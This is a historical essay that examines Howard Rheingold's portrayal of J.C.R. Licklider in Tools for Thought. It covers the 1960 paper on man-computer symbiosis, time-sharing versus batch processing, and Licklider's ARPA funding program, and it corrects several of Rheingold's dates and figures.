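# Howard Rheingold on J.C.R. Licklider, Man-Computer Symbiosis and ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office

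## Rheingold's book and the computing it describes

J.C.R. Licklider (1915–1990) was an American psychologist who moved from hearing research to computer research. From 1962 to 1964 he directed the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO) of the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), the research funder that the US Defense Department created after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The grants he made there paid for much of the early work on computers that people could use directly. His best-known paper, "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), proposed a close working partnership in which people set goals and judge results while computers do the routine work between decisions.

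The American writer Howard Rheingold (1985) made Licklider a central figure of *Tools for Thought*, a popular history of computers as aids to thinking. Rheingold credits Licklider's ideas and ARPA's money with turning the computer from a calculating machine into a partner for its user. Historians who have since studied Licklider's papers at MIT accept much of this account but dispute parts of it.

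### The book and its argument

Rheingold came to computers through an interest in the mind. Before *Tools for Thought* he co-wrote a book on creativity, and he is now better known for *The Virtual Community* (1993), about life online. John Brockman, who had known him for fifteen years, wrote in Edge's *Digerati* (1996) that Rheingold was not a technologist and had always considered himself a writer. Brockman also ranked *Tools for Thought* among the best books on modern technology, but he was not a neutral judge, since Rheingold thanks him in the acknowledgments.

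Rheingold explains in a preface to the online text that the project began when he came across the work of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) and of Douglas Engelbart, which other reporters in Silicon Valley were ignoring. Researchers at PARC had been using a personal computer called the Alto since 1974. Engelbart, an engineer, had spent decades on a system for "augmenting" human intellect, that is, using computers to extend what people can think and do. The press was covering teenagers who founded companies in garages, but Rheingold thought the more important story was older, and he went looking for the people who had wanted such machines before anyone could build them.

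Rheingold interviewed several of the book's subjects who were still working. Licklider, by then back at MIT, gave him recollections in 1983. That same year Rheingold visited Robert Taylor, a psychologist by training who had run IPTO in the later 1960s and then helped build up PARC. Simon & Schuster published the book in 1985. MIT Press reissued it in April 2000 with a new chapter of interviews from 1999, in which Rheingold went back to Taylor, Engelbart and three others to see how their predictions had fared. Licklider had died in 1990.

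Rheingold claims that the idea of the computer as an aid to thought came from a few dissenters. Around 1950, he writes, nearly everyone who built or used computers regarded them as "mysterious devices meant to be used in mathematical calculations", too fragile and costly for anyone but specialists. The dissenters, who could be counted "on the fingers of one hand", suspected that a machine that responded quickly enough could help a person build models, compare alternatives and look for patterns in a mass of information. According to Rheingold, this idea did not originate in the computer industry, in academic computer science or among the hobbyists who assembled home computers in the 1970s.

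Besides recounting the history, Rheingold holds that the point of a personal computer is to leave people the work they do best and give machines the rest. He does not expect any machine to replace the human mind, "at least not in the foreseeable future". He sounds less confident in the final chapter, where he discusses the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's warning against treating every human problem as computable. He hopes for partnership, but concludes that society still has to decide whether computers will be "our masters, our servants, or our partners".

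Rheingold tends to combine his history of personal computing with a hope about how computers should be used. A small group of outsiders might well have started personal computing without agreeing that machines should assist thinkers and never replace them. Much of the later argument about Licklider depends on keeping the history separate from the hope.

Rheingold sorts his characters into three generations. The "patriarchs" worked out the principles of computation, mostly before computers existed or while the first ones were being built. They include Charles Babbage and Ada Lovelace, who planned a mechanical computer in Victorian London, the logician George Boole, and the twentieth-century mathematicians Alan Turing, John von Neumann, Norbert Wiener and Claude Shannon. The "pioneers" already had computers and tried to change what people did with them: Licklider, Engelbart, Taylor, and Alan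 Kay, who designed software at PARC. The "infonauts" were younger people experimenting with the results in the early 1980s, such as Brenda Laurel, who wanted to build simulated worlds for play and learning, and Ted Nelson, who had spent years planning a universal electronic library.

Licklider comes first among the pioneers. Rheingold calls him "the one man whose vision enabled hundreds" of like-minded designers to take computing in a new direction. In the same chapter, Rheingold concedes that it has become steadily harder since the 1950s to credit any breakthrough to an individual, as research teams have multiplied in universities, companies and the military, but this is difficult to reflect in a book built from profiles.

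### One program, from cards to printout

The dissenters objected to a way of using computers called batch processing. Suppose an engineer around 1960 wants to calculate the airflow over a wing. She writes a program in a language such as FORTRAN, then puts it and its data on punched cards, enough to fill a shoebox. She may not touch the computer herself, so she carries the box to the computer center and hands it to an administrator, who decides when her job will run. The computer then reads the cards, runs the program from beginning to end and prints the results. She comes back hours or days later for what Rheingold describes as "a thick printout and a hefty bill".

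If the programmer has left out a comma, the printout may contain only an error report, and she must correct the card and hand in the box again. At MIT's Computation Center in the late 1950s, the wait for each attempt ran from 3 to 36 hours. At twelve hours per attempt, a programmer who found ten mistakes one at a time would spend five days on them. The computer would run her program for only a small part of that time, since a typical test run at MIT took about three minutes. In three minutes the machine could carry out seven million instructions, while the program being tested might contain five hundred.

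Batch processing made economic sense because a large computer cost millions of dollars, and a queue of prepared jobs kept it working while people waited. Rheingold makes batch processing sound like mere obstruction by calling the administrators a "priesthood" and the procedure a ritual. For many tasks, though, the wait was no hardship. Rheingold gives the example of a company that must work out pay for 10,000 employees every other Friday. The question is known in advance and never changes, so nobody needs to intervene while the job is running. Batch processing fails when the next question depends on the last answer, as it does for an engineer who wants to see the airflow, alter the wing and look again, or for a scientist who does not yet know which relationship in the data matters.

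### Using the machine directly, and sharing it

Interactive computing means using a computer directly and getting answers quickly enough to guide the next step. Licklider had his decisive experience of it at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a consulting firm near MIT that acquired an early PDP-1, a computer made by the young Digital Equipment Corporation. The machine was cheap for its time, at about a quarter of a million dollars, and no bigger than a couple of refrigerators. Users loaded programs on paper tape and could change the tape while the program was running. In 1983, Licklider told Rheingold that he had undergone "a kind of religious conversion".

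Some engineers had been using computers interactively for years before Licklider's conversion. At MIT and its Lincoln Laboratory, a center for secret defense research, they sat at machines such as Whirlwind and the TX-2 and worked with display screens. In the 1950s, the Air Force's SAGE system, which tracked aircraft approaching the United States, gave its operators screens and light pens, and IBM helped build its computers. Rheingold reports all of this, but it fits awkwardly with his thesis that the computer industry could imagine only calculation, since IBM, the industry's largest firm, was helping to make interactive machines. The thesis holds up better as a claim about purpose. SAGE operators used their screens to follow a fixed air-defense procedure, and few people had proposed giving a scientist such a screen to think through her own problem.

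Cost was an obstacle to that proposal. A person at a computer spends most of the time reading, typing or deciding what to do next, and a machine reserved for that person sits idle meanwhile. The remedy was time-sharing, in which several users share one computer through separate terminals, usually electric typewriters in early systems. A supervising program runs the first user's job briefly, records where it stopped, and moves on to the second user's. After the last user's job, it returns to the first and resumes it from where it stopped. If the program cycles through the jobs quickly enough, each user seems to have the whole machine.

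Sharing a computer works because people are so much slower than the machine. Rheingold says that a computer can perform millions of operations in the time a fast typist needs for one keystroke, and that it switches between users "every few millionths of a second". Both figures are wrong for the period. The MIT machine that carried out seven million instructions in three minutes ran about 39,000 a second. It could therefore execute roughly 4,000 instructions between the keystrokes of a typist striking ten keys a second. Each instruction took about 25 millionths of a second, so the machine could not have switched users every few millionths. Still, 4,000 instructions can do a good deal of work, and people pause to think for far longer than the gap between keystrokes. If each user needs one second of computing in every thirty, one machine can in principle serve about thirty people, minus the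 capacity lost to switching.

Such a system needed more than a fast processor. In *An Experimental Time-Sharing System*, Corbató, Daggett and Daley (1962) at MIT described one that ran on an IBM 7090, along with a method for deciding whose program should run next. The computer also had to protect its memory so that one user's faulty program could not overwrite another's. *An Experimental Time-Sharing System* distinguishes two meanings that "time-sharing" had among engineers. One was running several jobs at once to get more use out of expensive hardware. The other, which the MIT group meant, was several people working at the machine at the same time. The group's chief complaint about existing practice was how long programmers waited to find their errors.

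Early time-sharing systems were small. The one that Licklider and his colleagues set up on BBN's PDP-1 served two users at first and later five, well short of the 20, 50 or 100 that Rheingold mentions. The impression of having a private machine also weakened as more people signed on, and programmers began doing their heavy work in the middle of the night. Taylor told Rheingold that when his researchers at PARC designed the Alto, the veterans of time-sharing insisted on "a computer that didn't run faster at night".

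*Time-sharing and batch-processing*, an early experiment, compared direct access to a computer through time-sharing with batch processing. The participants were professionals who were not programmers and who used a computer to help them solve problems and make decisions. The two methods cost about the same, but those with time-sharing performed much better, solved problems faster and liked the system more. There were signs that they would have spent considerably less if they had stopped on reaching the standard of the batch users. One experiment cannot settle whether direct access helps people think better in every kind of work, but this one studied the kind of user Rheingold's pioneers had in mind, and its results supported them.

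### Licklider's career and Rheingold's evidence

Licklider earned his doctorate in psychology at the University of Rochester in 1942 and studied how people hear at Harvard's Psycho-Acoustic Laboratory during the war. He taught at Harvard until 1950 and then at MIT, where he also advised Lincoln Laboratory. In 1957 he moved to BBN, which he left in 1962 to become the first director of IPTO. He went to IBM in 1964 as a consultant to its director of research and was back at MIT as a visiting professor by 1966. He directed Project MAC, MIT's large time-sharing program, from 1967 to 1970, and returned to IPTO for a second term in 1974 and 1975. He remained a professor at MIT until 1985.

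Rheingold puts the start of the Project MAC job in 1968, which is off by a year but changes nothing. Other errors matter more, and they reflect how he worked. *Tools for Thought* is journalism, and its account of Licklider draws on few documents. The chapter on him has five footnotes, all citing the 1960 paper. Most of the rest comes from what Licklider and Taylor remembered in 1983, about twenty years after the events, when personal computers were already on sale and both men had reason to see their own work as the origin of them. Taylor, for example, believed that personal computing grew directly out of Licklider's time-sharing research, but he had inherited Licklider's office. He also told Rheingold that IBM ignored ARPA's work on time-sharing and then rushed out a system that "bombed", a story Rheingold prints without a reply from IBM.

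Interviews like these are good evidence of what people hoped for and how they reacted to a new machine, and they are most convincing when the speaker admits something against his own interest. Licklider told Rheingold that at first he "never dreamed" it would become affordable to give everybody a computer, an admission he would have left out if he had been determined to claim the personal computer as his own idea.

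Rheingold's account is poor evidence for the order of events. He dates Licklider's "religious conversion" to 1957 and 1958, though the PDP-1 that he says brought it about did not reach BBN until 1959. He also says Licklider wrote *Libraries of the Future*, a book about computerized libraries, in 1959 and only afterwards started to think about a partnership between people and computers. But "Man-Computer Symbiosis" appeared in March 1960, Licklider's group at BBN began its library research the following winter, and the book came out in 1965.

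## The 1960 paper on man-computer symbiosis

Rheingold presents Licklider's idea as the result of a chain of discoveries. His chapter on Licklider starts in the spring of 1957, when Licklider was at MIT trying to model how the brain perceives pitch. The model had outgrown both hand calculation and the analog computers of the day, and he was spending more time managing numbers than thinking about hearing. He looked for studies of how scientists spend their working hours, found none, and began noting down everything he did. The notes persuaded him that machines could do most of this work better. At first he wanted only an "electronic file clerk". Then he moved to BBN, had his "religious conversion" at the PDP-1, and began to compare what brains and computers each do well. According to Rheingold, that comparison led Licklider to the idea of a partnership between people and computers.

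Rheingold contrasts this ambition with that of the young MIT researchers who were founding artificial intelligence. He writes that they might have thought a file clerk too trivial to bother with, since they "were more interested in replacing the scientist than the scientist's file clerk". Licklider left chess programs and translating machines to them. In Rheingold's telling, Licklider wondered whether people and computers might do best as partners, with neither "a master-slave relationship nor an uneasy truce between competitors". Those phrases are Rheingold's, and Licklider's paper doesn't mention masters or slaves.

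### The self-study of 1957

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) describes Licklider's self-study briefly and with many disclaimers. He wanted something like a factory time-and-motion study, which times each step of a job, for mental work. Through the spring and summer of 1957, he tried to record what "one moderately technical person" did during the hours that person regarded as work. He was the only subject, and he admitted that the sample was inadequate. The records were also incomplete. He soon noticed that the main thing he did was keep records, and he gave up the detail he had planned because recording the record-keeping would have led to an infinite regress. This reads as a joke about the method, but Rheingold presents it as a finding that Licklider's main occupation was keeping records of everything else.

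Licklider spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think. He searched for information, calculated, plotted graphs and taught an assistant to plot them. He hoped this pattern was not typical but feared it was. The figure is closer to an impression than a measurement, because he published no log, total of hours or rule for separating preparation from thinking.

Licklider's best example involves six experiments that measured how much speech listeners understood at different ratios of speech to background noise. No two experimenters had defined or measured that ratio in the same way. Suppose one measures speech at its loudest peaks, another uses the average level, and the peaks are 12 decibels above the average. For the same recording, the first will report a ratio 12 decibels higher, so the two curves will look different even if the listeners understood exactly the same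 words. To compare them, someone has to shift one curve by 12 decibels and redraw it. Licklider spent several hours on calculations to put his six sets of data into comparable form, and then needed only a few seconds to see what he wanted to know.

A person has to choose the common measure and decide what the finished graph means, but the conversion and plotting follow rules. Still, the job suits batch processing less well than a company payroll does. Licklider could not have ordered a program for it in advance, because he learned which conversions he needed only by finding that the definitions disagreed. He notes that nobody can foresee the order of such operations, which keeps changing.

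Even taken at face value, the 85 percent figure limits how much a computer could speed up this kind of work. If a machine did all the preparation instantly, Licklider could do the same thinking in 15 percent of the time, or between six and seven times as fast. If it only halved the preparation, he would work about 1.7 times as fast. Licklider also saw a gain beyond speed. He had been choosing problems to an "embarrassingly great extent" by whether the clerical work was feasible, so a faster assistant might have changed which questions he tried to answer.

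### What Licklider meant by symbiosis

Licklider opens the paper with the fig tree. Only one insect pollinates it, and the insect's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so neither species can survive without the other. Biologists call such a close union of two dissimilar organisms symbiosis. Licklider writes that many systems combined people with machines in 1960, but none was a symbiosis between a person and a computer.

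Licklider distinguishes symbiosis from two arrangements that already existed. One was "mechanically extended man", a phrase he takes from the engineer J. D. North, in which a person supplies all the initiative and direction and the machine merely extends an arm or an eye. The other was the "semi-automatic" system, in which designers aim for full automation, fall short, and hire people to do what the machine cannot, so that the people help the machine more than it helps them.

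Licklider wanted computers to help with formulative thinking, or working out what the problem is. A conventional program could branch according to its results, but the programmer had to foresee every branch, and the work stopped if something unforeseen came up. Licklider accepted that this was no great disadvantage when people could think a problem through beforehand. But many problems are easier to solve by guided trial and error, with the computer exposing flaws in the reasoning, and some cannot even be stated without a computer's help.

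He also wanted computers to keep pace with events. In his example, a commander tries to direct a battle by batch processing, but the results arrive long after the battle is over. The commander formulates the problem today and spends tomorrow with a programmer. The following week, the computer takes 5 minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to run it, then prints 20 feet of numbers that only suggest a tactic to explore by simulation.

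### Who does what

Licklider divides the labor between people and computers by comparing their abilities. People are "noisy, narrow-band devices" who handle information slowly, but their nervous systems do many things at once and they can change their plans when they learn something new. Computers are fast and accurate, but they perform only one or a few elementary operations at a time and only follow their programs.

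Licklider therefore has people set the goals, form hypotheses, ask questions and judge the results. They also contribute vague but useful memories, for example that someone did relevant work around 1947 and probably published it in a certain journal. The computer turns a hypothesis into a model, tests it against data, runs simulations and plots the results however the person asks. In the speech example, Licklider would choose the common measure, the computer would convert the six curves and draw them, and he would look at them before asking his next question.

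People also deal with improbable situations. Licklider points out that many small probabilities can add up to a large one. If a system is exposed to 1,000 independent kinds of mishap, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of happening on a given day, at least one will happen on roughly one day in ten. No programmer can prepare for them all, so a person has to handle the rest.

The division of labor is less tidy than Rheingold suggests. Licklider also assigns the computer some judgment. It should evaluate proposed actions statistically when there is enough basis for a formal analysis, and do as much diagnosis and pattern-matching as it usefully can, though with "a clearly secondary status" in that work. He expects the two contributions to blend so completely in many tasks that an analyst could hardly separate them. The fig tree is a poor analogy for this arrangement because Licklider's computer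 does not depend on its user as the insect depends on the tree. For most of the paper, the computer resembles a very capable assistant. It comes closest to being a partner when it finds a flaw in the user's reasoning or proposes an action the user had not considered.

### Five things the partnership needed

Licklider wrote that neither the equipment nor the programs for symbiosis existed, and he listed five requirements. One was a way around the mismatch in speed between people and computers. A large computer was too fast and too costly to wait for one person, so he proposed time-sharing.

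Man-computer symbiosis also required cheaper memory. Storing any sizable part of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at 1960 prices, cost billions of dollars. Licklider proposed storing only the numerical parts and the references, and leaving the rest in books, which he admired as pieces of engineering. Some of the computer's memory would be permanent, so the machine could read it any number of times but never erase it.

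The memory also needed better organization. Edward Fredkin, a colleague of Licklider's at BBN, had devised trie memory, in which the letters of an item's name lead the computer to the item. To look up "Egan, J. P.", the computer starts at a fixed place in memory, where the letter E gives it the address of the next place. There G gives it another address, and so on until a marker ends the name and points to the record. Names that begin with the same letters share a path until they differ, so a user who finds nothing under "Egan, J. P." can go back a step or two and find "Egan, James".

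Licklider thought language might be the most serious obstacle. People give one another goals, but programmers had to give computers every step. He writes that nobody leaves Boston for Los Angeles with a complete specification of the route, and that travelers correct their course as they reduce the remaining distance. He saw two ways to let people instruct computers by goal. Researchers could write programs that work out how to reach a stated goal, or build a stock of routines that users call by name and string together like words. He thought the second was simpler and likely to come sooner, though few people were working on it.

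The last requirement was better equipment for input and output. Most computers offered nothing more immediate than an electric typewriter. Licklider wanted a desk surface on which the user and the computer could both draw and write, and the computer would replace the user's rough block capitals with neat type. For teams, he wanted a large wall display with individual controls. He also considered speech, partly because military commanders and company presidents could not be taken away from work to learn typing. He doubted that presidents would need it, since business usually moves slowly enough for briefings, but a commander might have only ten minutes to make a critical decision. Useful conversation would require a vocabulary of about 2,000 words, and several organizations were willing to try to build a system that could recognize that many within five years.

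Several of these requirements called for work in artificial intelligence, including programs that find their own way to a goal and machines that read handwriting or understand speech. Rheingold's contrast between Licklider and the AI founders is accurate about what they hoped to build first, but Licklider needed much of what the founders were trying to invent.

### Air defense and the 1957 manuscript

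Licklider's papers at MIT include a typescript dated August 20, 1957, titled "The Truly SAGE System or Toward a Man-Machine System for Thinking". The pun suggests that the Air Force's SAGE system was not yet wise enough. Licklider wrote it for a special study by the National Academy of Sciences and the Air Force's research command, and his stated purpose was to improve scientific and technical thinking. He describes scientists and engineers who share a large computer and communicate with it by speaking, typing, or writing and drawing on a flat surface. Helpers he calls "impedance matchers", after a device that lets two electrical circuits work together, would assist them with the equipment. He argues that the thinkers and the machine together would be more effective than either alone.

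Licklider had therefore described the partnership in writing about two years before the PDP-1 reached BBN. The machine may have strengthened his belief in it, but cannot have given him the idea, although Rheingold's sequence implies that it did. The manuscript dates from the same months as the self-study, so the dates do not show whether Licklider drew his plan from what he learned about his own working day, as Rheingold supposes, or began timing himself because he already had the plan and wanted evidence for it.

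The manuscript supports another of Rheingold's claims, that the seeds of symbiosis were "undoubtedly" planted when Licklider was advising on displays for air defense centers. Licklider had joined an MIT study of air defense in 1951, and he took SAGE's screens and linked computers as the starting point for a system that would serve scientists.

By the summer of 1958, Licklider and other members of an Air Force study committee were using the phrase "man-computer symbiosis". He presented the idea on the committee's behalf that November, starting with a joke in which a president presses a golden button and the computer replies that it is glad he asked. He wanted his audience to stop expecting full automation soon. He complained that SAGE's designers had meant it to be largely automatic and had brought in operators for the tasks its computers could not handle. The passage on "semi-automatic" systems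 in the 1960 paper makes the same complaint in general terms.

In a note on the paper's first page, Licklider acknowledges that the Air Force Office of Scientific Research largely paid for the background work. This helps explain why he mentions commanders so often in a paper about scientific thinking. The Air Force had to choose between automating its officers' decisions and giving them better tools, and Licklider was arguing for tools. In a report he drafted for the Air Force's scientific advisers in 1961, he presented symbiosis as the most practical line of research but also recommended funding artificial intelligence.

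Licklider was on friendly terms with the AI researchers Rheingold contrasts him with. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, attended Licklider's seminar at Harvard in the late 1940s and later named him as a mentor. The two built electronic devices together for experiments on learning. John McCarthy, another founder, helped develop the time-sharing system at BBN. In the 1957 manuscript, Licklider saw little reason to confine either the person or the machine to "what, at the outset, appears to be his zone", and he urged research on artificial intelligence because it would make it easier to connect person and machine.

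### How long the partnership would last

Near the start of the 1960 paper, Licklider writes that symbiosis is probably not the final form of complex technological systems, and that machines may in time outdo the human brain at most of what people then thought only it could do. He mentions an IBM program that proved geometry theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. To avoid a dispute with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", a phrase that counts him among them, he grants that machines alone will eventually do most of the thinking.

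Licklider says that he is conceding the point to avoid an argument, but another passage suggests that he meant it. When he assigns the setting of goals to people, he adds "at least in the early years", and he is not arguing with anyone in that part of the paper.

Licklider cites an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance before 1980. By his reckoning, that left about five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be the most creative and exciting in intellectual history. His case for partnership therefore rests on what machines could not yet do. He gives no reason for people to keep setting the goals if machines became better at it, so the paper cannot support the principle that computers should assist thinkers and never replace them.

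In his chapter on Licklider, Rheingold omits the concession and mentions only a "transitional phase" in which people would begin to build machines that could learn to communicate with them. In the opening chapter, he quotes the paper's hope for a new kind of thinking but leaves out the time limit. He includes it six chapters after the one on Licklider, in a discussion of expert systems, which are programs that apply the rules human specialists use. There he reports that Licklider saw symbiosis as an "intermediate step" before machines surpass people, and allows that the partnership may last "only a few human generations". In the final chapter, he omits the limit again and says Licklider believed that symbiosis would steer the planet through the dangerous decades ahead, a prediction that does not appear in the 1960 paper.

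## Licklider's funding program at ARPA

In October 1962, Licklider gained the means to fund the research his 1960 paper had called for. According to Rheingold, ARPA's director, Jack Ruina, wanted to computerize military command and control, which involves tracking a conflict and directing forces in it. Licklider recalled persuading him that interactive computing was relevant both to that work and to "the whole world of day-to-day business". Rheingold writes that Licklider's move into the Pentagon marked the beginning of the age of personal computing as much as any other event of the time.

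Licklider gave the historians Aspray and Norberg a less purposeful account in *J. C. R. Licklider Interview* (1988). He said that he and Fred Frick, a psychologist at Lincoln Laboratory, went to see Ruina together. Both liked the idea, but neither wanted to leave his job. Eugene Fubini, a senior Pentagon research official, convinced them that one of them had to take the ARPA job, and they tossed a coin. Licklider had argued his case to Fubini and Ruina with much the same battle example he used in his 1960 paper.

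### Budget and grants

Most research agencies at the time relied on peer review, in which anonymous experts judge each proposal. Rheingold says ARPA bypassed it by letting its administrators deal directly with researchers. In his account, Licklider started with thirteen research groups and gave them "thirty or forty times the budget" they were used to.

Licklider remembered having about $14 million in total. Some $7 million or $9 million of that was already going to the System Development Corporation (SDC), a company in Santa Monica, California, that had written software for SAGE and held the office's only contract when he arrived. He hoped to support about ten laboratories with the rest. One would get well over $1 million, and he thought $300,000 was the least that would pay for a computer and the people to run it. One large laboratory and nine of the smallest size would have cost about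 $4 million, which he could afford.

Rheingold's multiple of thirty or forty can be true of only some of these groups. A $300,000 grant is thirty to forty times a budget of $7,500 to $10,000, which is believable for a professor with a small research contract. But SDC, the largest recipient, already had millions of dollars, and Licklider cut its funding slightly.

The number thirteen is also doubtful. In April 1963, Licklider wrote to the nine organizations he was then funding: MIT, Stanford, Berkeley, UCLA, the Carnegie Institute of Technology, the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), SDC and two other companies. Rheingold names ten of his thirteen, and only six of those are among the nine. Licklider may have been funding thirteen by the time he left in 1964, but he started with fewer. One of Rheingold's ten, the University of Utah, did not found its computer science department until 1965.

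Rheingold is right about the speed. ARPA issued orders, and friendly agencies such as the Office of Naval Research turned them into contracts and collected progress reports. Licklider believed that one grant went from idea to contract in two weeks. Someone warned him that a government employee could not simply write proposals for applicants, so he toured laboratories asking who wanted one of the Air Force's surplus SAGE computers. Nobody did, but the conversations led to proposals. When a good researcher could not write an acceptable proposal, Licklider sometimes practically wrote it for them.

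This system depended heavily on what Licklider knew and whom he trusted. He turned away a mathematical project he thought was excellent, because he could not tell whether it was original. He also faced little organized criticism. An official in the Defense Secretary's office once got a younger man to write a letter questioning the program's value. The younger man warned Licklider, and the two agreed to forget about it.

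### Building tools with tools

Rheingold calls the funding program's method "bootstrapping". Researchers would get a computer interactive enough to help them design a more interactive one, and then repeat the process. For example, a programmer who can find errors at a terminal in minutes can write a better editing program, which everyone on the machine can then use to write their next programs.

Licklider defended giving researchers expensive machines on economic grounds. He estimated that the computing power a dollar could buy doubled every two years, and so would grow sixteenfold in eight. Someone designing a system for ordinary users eight years ahead should therefore work on a machine sixteen times as powerful as those users could currently afford. A computer that would sell for $10,000 in eight years was thus worth $160,000 to a laboratory that wanted to learn how it could be used.

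SDC, an early test of the program, had a large computer of the SAGE family, the Q-32, which it used for batch processing, to Licklider's annoyance. Rheingold writes that Licklider set up a group from MIT and BBN to help SDC change over to time-sharing. Licklider recalled that he "studiously avoided" funding BBN, his former employer. Instead, he gave a contract to a small firm that Edward Fredkin had started, so that Fredkin could take the Cambridge approach to Santa Monica. Schwartz, Coffman and Weissman report in *A General-Purpose Time-Sharing System* that SDC had its time-sharing system working by June 1963.

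### Whether symbiosis became a national goal

Rheingold says that symbiosis went from an obscure hypothesis to "a national goal" once Licklider was at ARPA. The government's stated aim was better command and control. In March 1961, President Kennedy asked Congress to fund it, and the Pentagon gave ARPA the job that June. ARPA then commissioned a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, which reported in November.

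The study's ultimate aim was an automated system, but it cautioned that people commonly overrated what computers could do and that a commander's staff would still have to handle most of the information. It recommended research on problem solving, learning, pattern perception and better languages for communication between machines and their users. The study supported much of what Licklider wanted, but it never mentioned time-sharing, which became his main expense.

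IPTO was also small. Russell (2001), in *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969*, puts its 1963 budget at about $12 million, less than 5 percent of ARPA's total. Ruina was busy with missile defense and the detection of nuclear tests, and Licklider described Ruina's supervision as "a kind of benign neglect". "National goal" exaggerates the program's standing, since Licklider had to explain its purpose even to officials in the Defense Secretary's office. They at first thought he was running a command and control office, and he took every chance to tell them that his mission was interactive computing.

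### Sketchpad and the preference for time-sharing

Ivan Sutherland, an MIT graduate student, attended a meeting on computer graphics but was not on the program. Licklider told Rheingold that Sutherland asked a speaker such a promising question that Licklider arranged for him to talk the next day. Sutherland showed slides of Sketchpad, the drawing program he was writing for his doctorate. Licklider said everyone in the room could see that it was much better than the work in the formal sessions.

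A Sketchpad user drew a line by touching a light pen to the screen, pressing a button and moving the pen, and the line extended as the pen moved. The program stored the relations between the parts of a drawing as well as the picture. A user could draw a rough six-sided figure, specify that its corners lay on a circle and its sides were equal, and watch it become a regular hexagon. Any later change to the hexagon also changed its copies.

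Sketchpad came close to the shared drawing surface that Licklider had asked for in 1960. It let a person change a model inside the computer by changing its picture. Rheingold reasonably calls it a dramatic answer to Licklider's search for "a fast model-builder".

Sketchpad is weaker evidence for what Licklider's grants achieved. Sutherland completed his thesis in January 1963, three months after Licklider arrived at the Pentagon. He had worked at Lincoln Laboratory on the TX-2, whose designer, Wesley Clark, believed that a person should have the whole machine to themselves. Clark had argued unsuccessfully against time-sharing in an MIT study group in 1960.

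Eight of Licklider's first nine organizations worked on time-sharing, which suited typewriters much better than screens. Someone typing a command can wait a second or two while the computer serves other people, but drawing with a light pen requires the computer to locate the pen and update the picture many times a second. Rheingold's chapter helped give Licklider his reputation as the visionary of interactive computing, but for the first two years he mainly funded a form of it that left little room for the graphics he admired.

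Licklider defended the choice by citing cost. Yet in a 1962 paper, he and Clark had written that cost mattered less in critical military systems, and that giving one person a medium-sized computer was "no longer wholly uneconomic". In 1988 he gave the more practical reason that researchers needed time-sharing systems before they could study how people and computers work together, and that the facilities for graphics did not yet exist.

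Licklider also insisted that MIT's Project MAC include graphics, and he particularly wanted the biologist Cyrus Levinthal to model protein molecules there on an experimental display. When he left ARPA in 1964, he recommended Sutherland as his successor.

### Engelbart's first year

Engelbart, who worked at SRI in Menlo Park, California, wanted to build a laboratory where people would use computers to write, organize ideas and solve problems together. His project seemed well suited to Licklider's office. According to Rheingold, ARPA began supporting it in 1964, when Robert Taylor, already at the agency, offered a million dollars for a time-sharing computer and about half a million a year for research.

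Engelbart remembered it differently in a memoir, *The Augmented Knowledge Workshop*. He had sent out many proposals without success. One agency sent a team of experts to visit him, then refused because the work needed advanced programmers and he was too far from the centers of computing to hire them. Licklider had funded him by early 1963. In this case, at least, an administrator who could ignore the usual reviewers made the better decision.

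Engelbart had asked for a local computer and an interactive workstation, but Licklider told him to connect a display to SDC's computer in Santa Monica, several hundred miles away, and to use a time-sharing system that SDC had not yet finished. Later that year, the project added a data link and a small computer in Menlo Park to manage it. The small computer cost more than $100,000 and loaded its programs from paper tape. After a crash, someone had to reload the program and then the latest taped copy of the user's file before work could resume.

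Engelbart called that first year "very unproductive" measured against his plan. He blamed "various reasons, not uncommon in pioneering ventures", so it would be unfair to blame only the shared computer. Licklider then offered more money for something closer to the original proposal, but not enough to pay for both a small staff and a computer. Taylor, who was still at NASA, saved the project with its funds. Rheingold mentions early money from NASA but leaves out the year with the Santa Monica machine. That year is awkward for Rheingold's story because Licklider's instructions held back the researcher who was trying hardest to build tools for thought.

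### Thinking centers

Licklider's idea of a thinking center helps explain why he would do this. He had written in 1960 that within ten or fifteen years a shared computer might combine a library with tools for symbiotic work, and that such centers could form a network. Sharing a computer would spread its cost and let people use each other's data and programs. If a chemist stored her measurements and a program for analyzing them on a shared computer, a colleague at another terminal could use both that afternoon. If she kept them on her own computer, the colleague would have to wait for her to send a copy. Engelbart's workstation would have been better for experiments with screens, but it would have contributed less to a common store of knowledge.

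Licklider described the idea at length in *Libraries of the Future* (1965). He wrote the book while he was running IPTO, though Rheingold obscures this by giving it an earlier date. The Council on Library Resources had paid for his group's library research at BBN, and he still owed it a final report. He dictated the report by a swimming pool for three or four hours a day during a meeting in Las Vegas. The council's head, Verner Clapp, distrusted computers but liked the report so much that he persuaded MIT Press to publish it.

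Most of the library was still imaginary, since the group's computer could hold only about three short technical articles. The book describes a four-level network, with users' consoles as the last level. The whole network depends on time-sharing, and Licklider cites systems at MIT, Carnegie and SDC as models for the lower levels. He was funding those systems through IPTO in the same years he was planning the library.

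The thinking center was never ARPA's official plan, and Licklider himself had only a loose idea of where the grants would lead. When asked in 1988 whether he'd had a clear vision, he said "it surely was not clear". He had wanted a supply of parts and methods that different people could assemble into different systems.

### Money for artificial intelligence

Four of the first nine organizations had budgets for artificial intelligence and also worked on time-sharing: Carnegie, Stanford, MIT, and SDC. Allen Newell led the AI work at Carnegie, John McCarthy at Stanford, and Marvin Minsky at MIT. Rheingold writes that MIT's Project MAC was the only place in ARPA's network where AI and the design of computer systems were still cooperating, but Licklider was paying for both at the other three organizations.

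The Pentagon was interested in AI as a way to automate command and control, but Licklider was careful not to promise that. In a paper for a military conference in November 1962, he argued that AI researchers were working on problems also basic to command and control, and that their tools would probably be useful for military information. AI also served the partnership between people and computers, as he had argued in 1957.

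He later gave the example of a program that simulates a Morse code operator. An academic would value it for what it showed about planning and perception, and an officer would want it to handle messages, so the same project could satisfy both.

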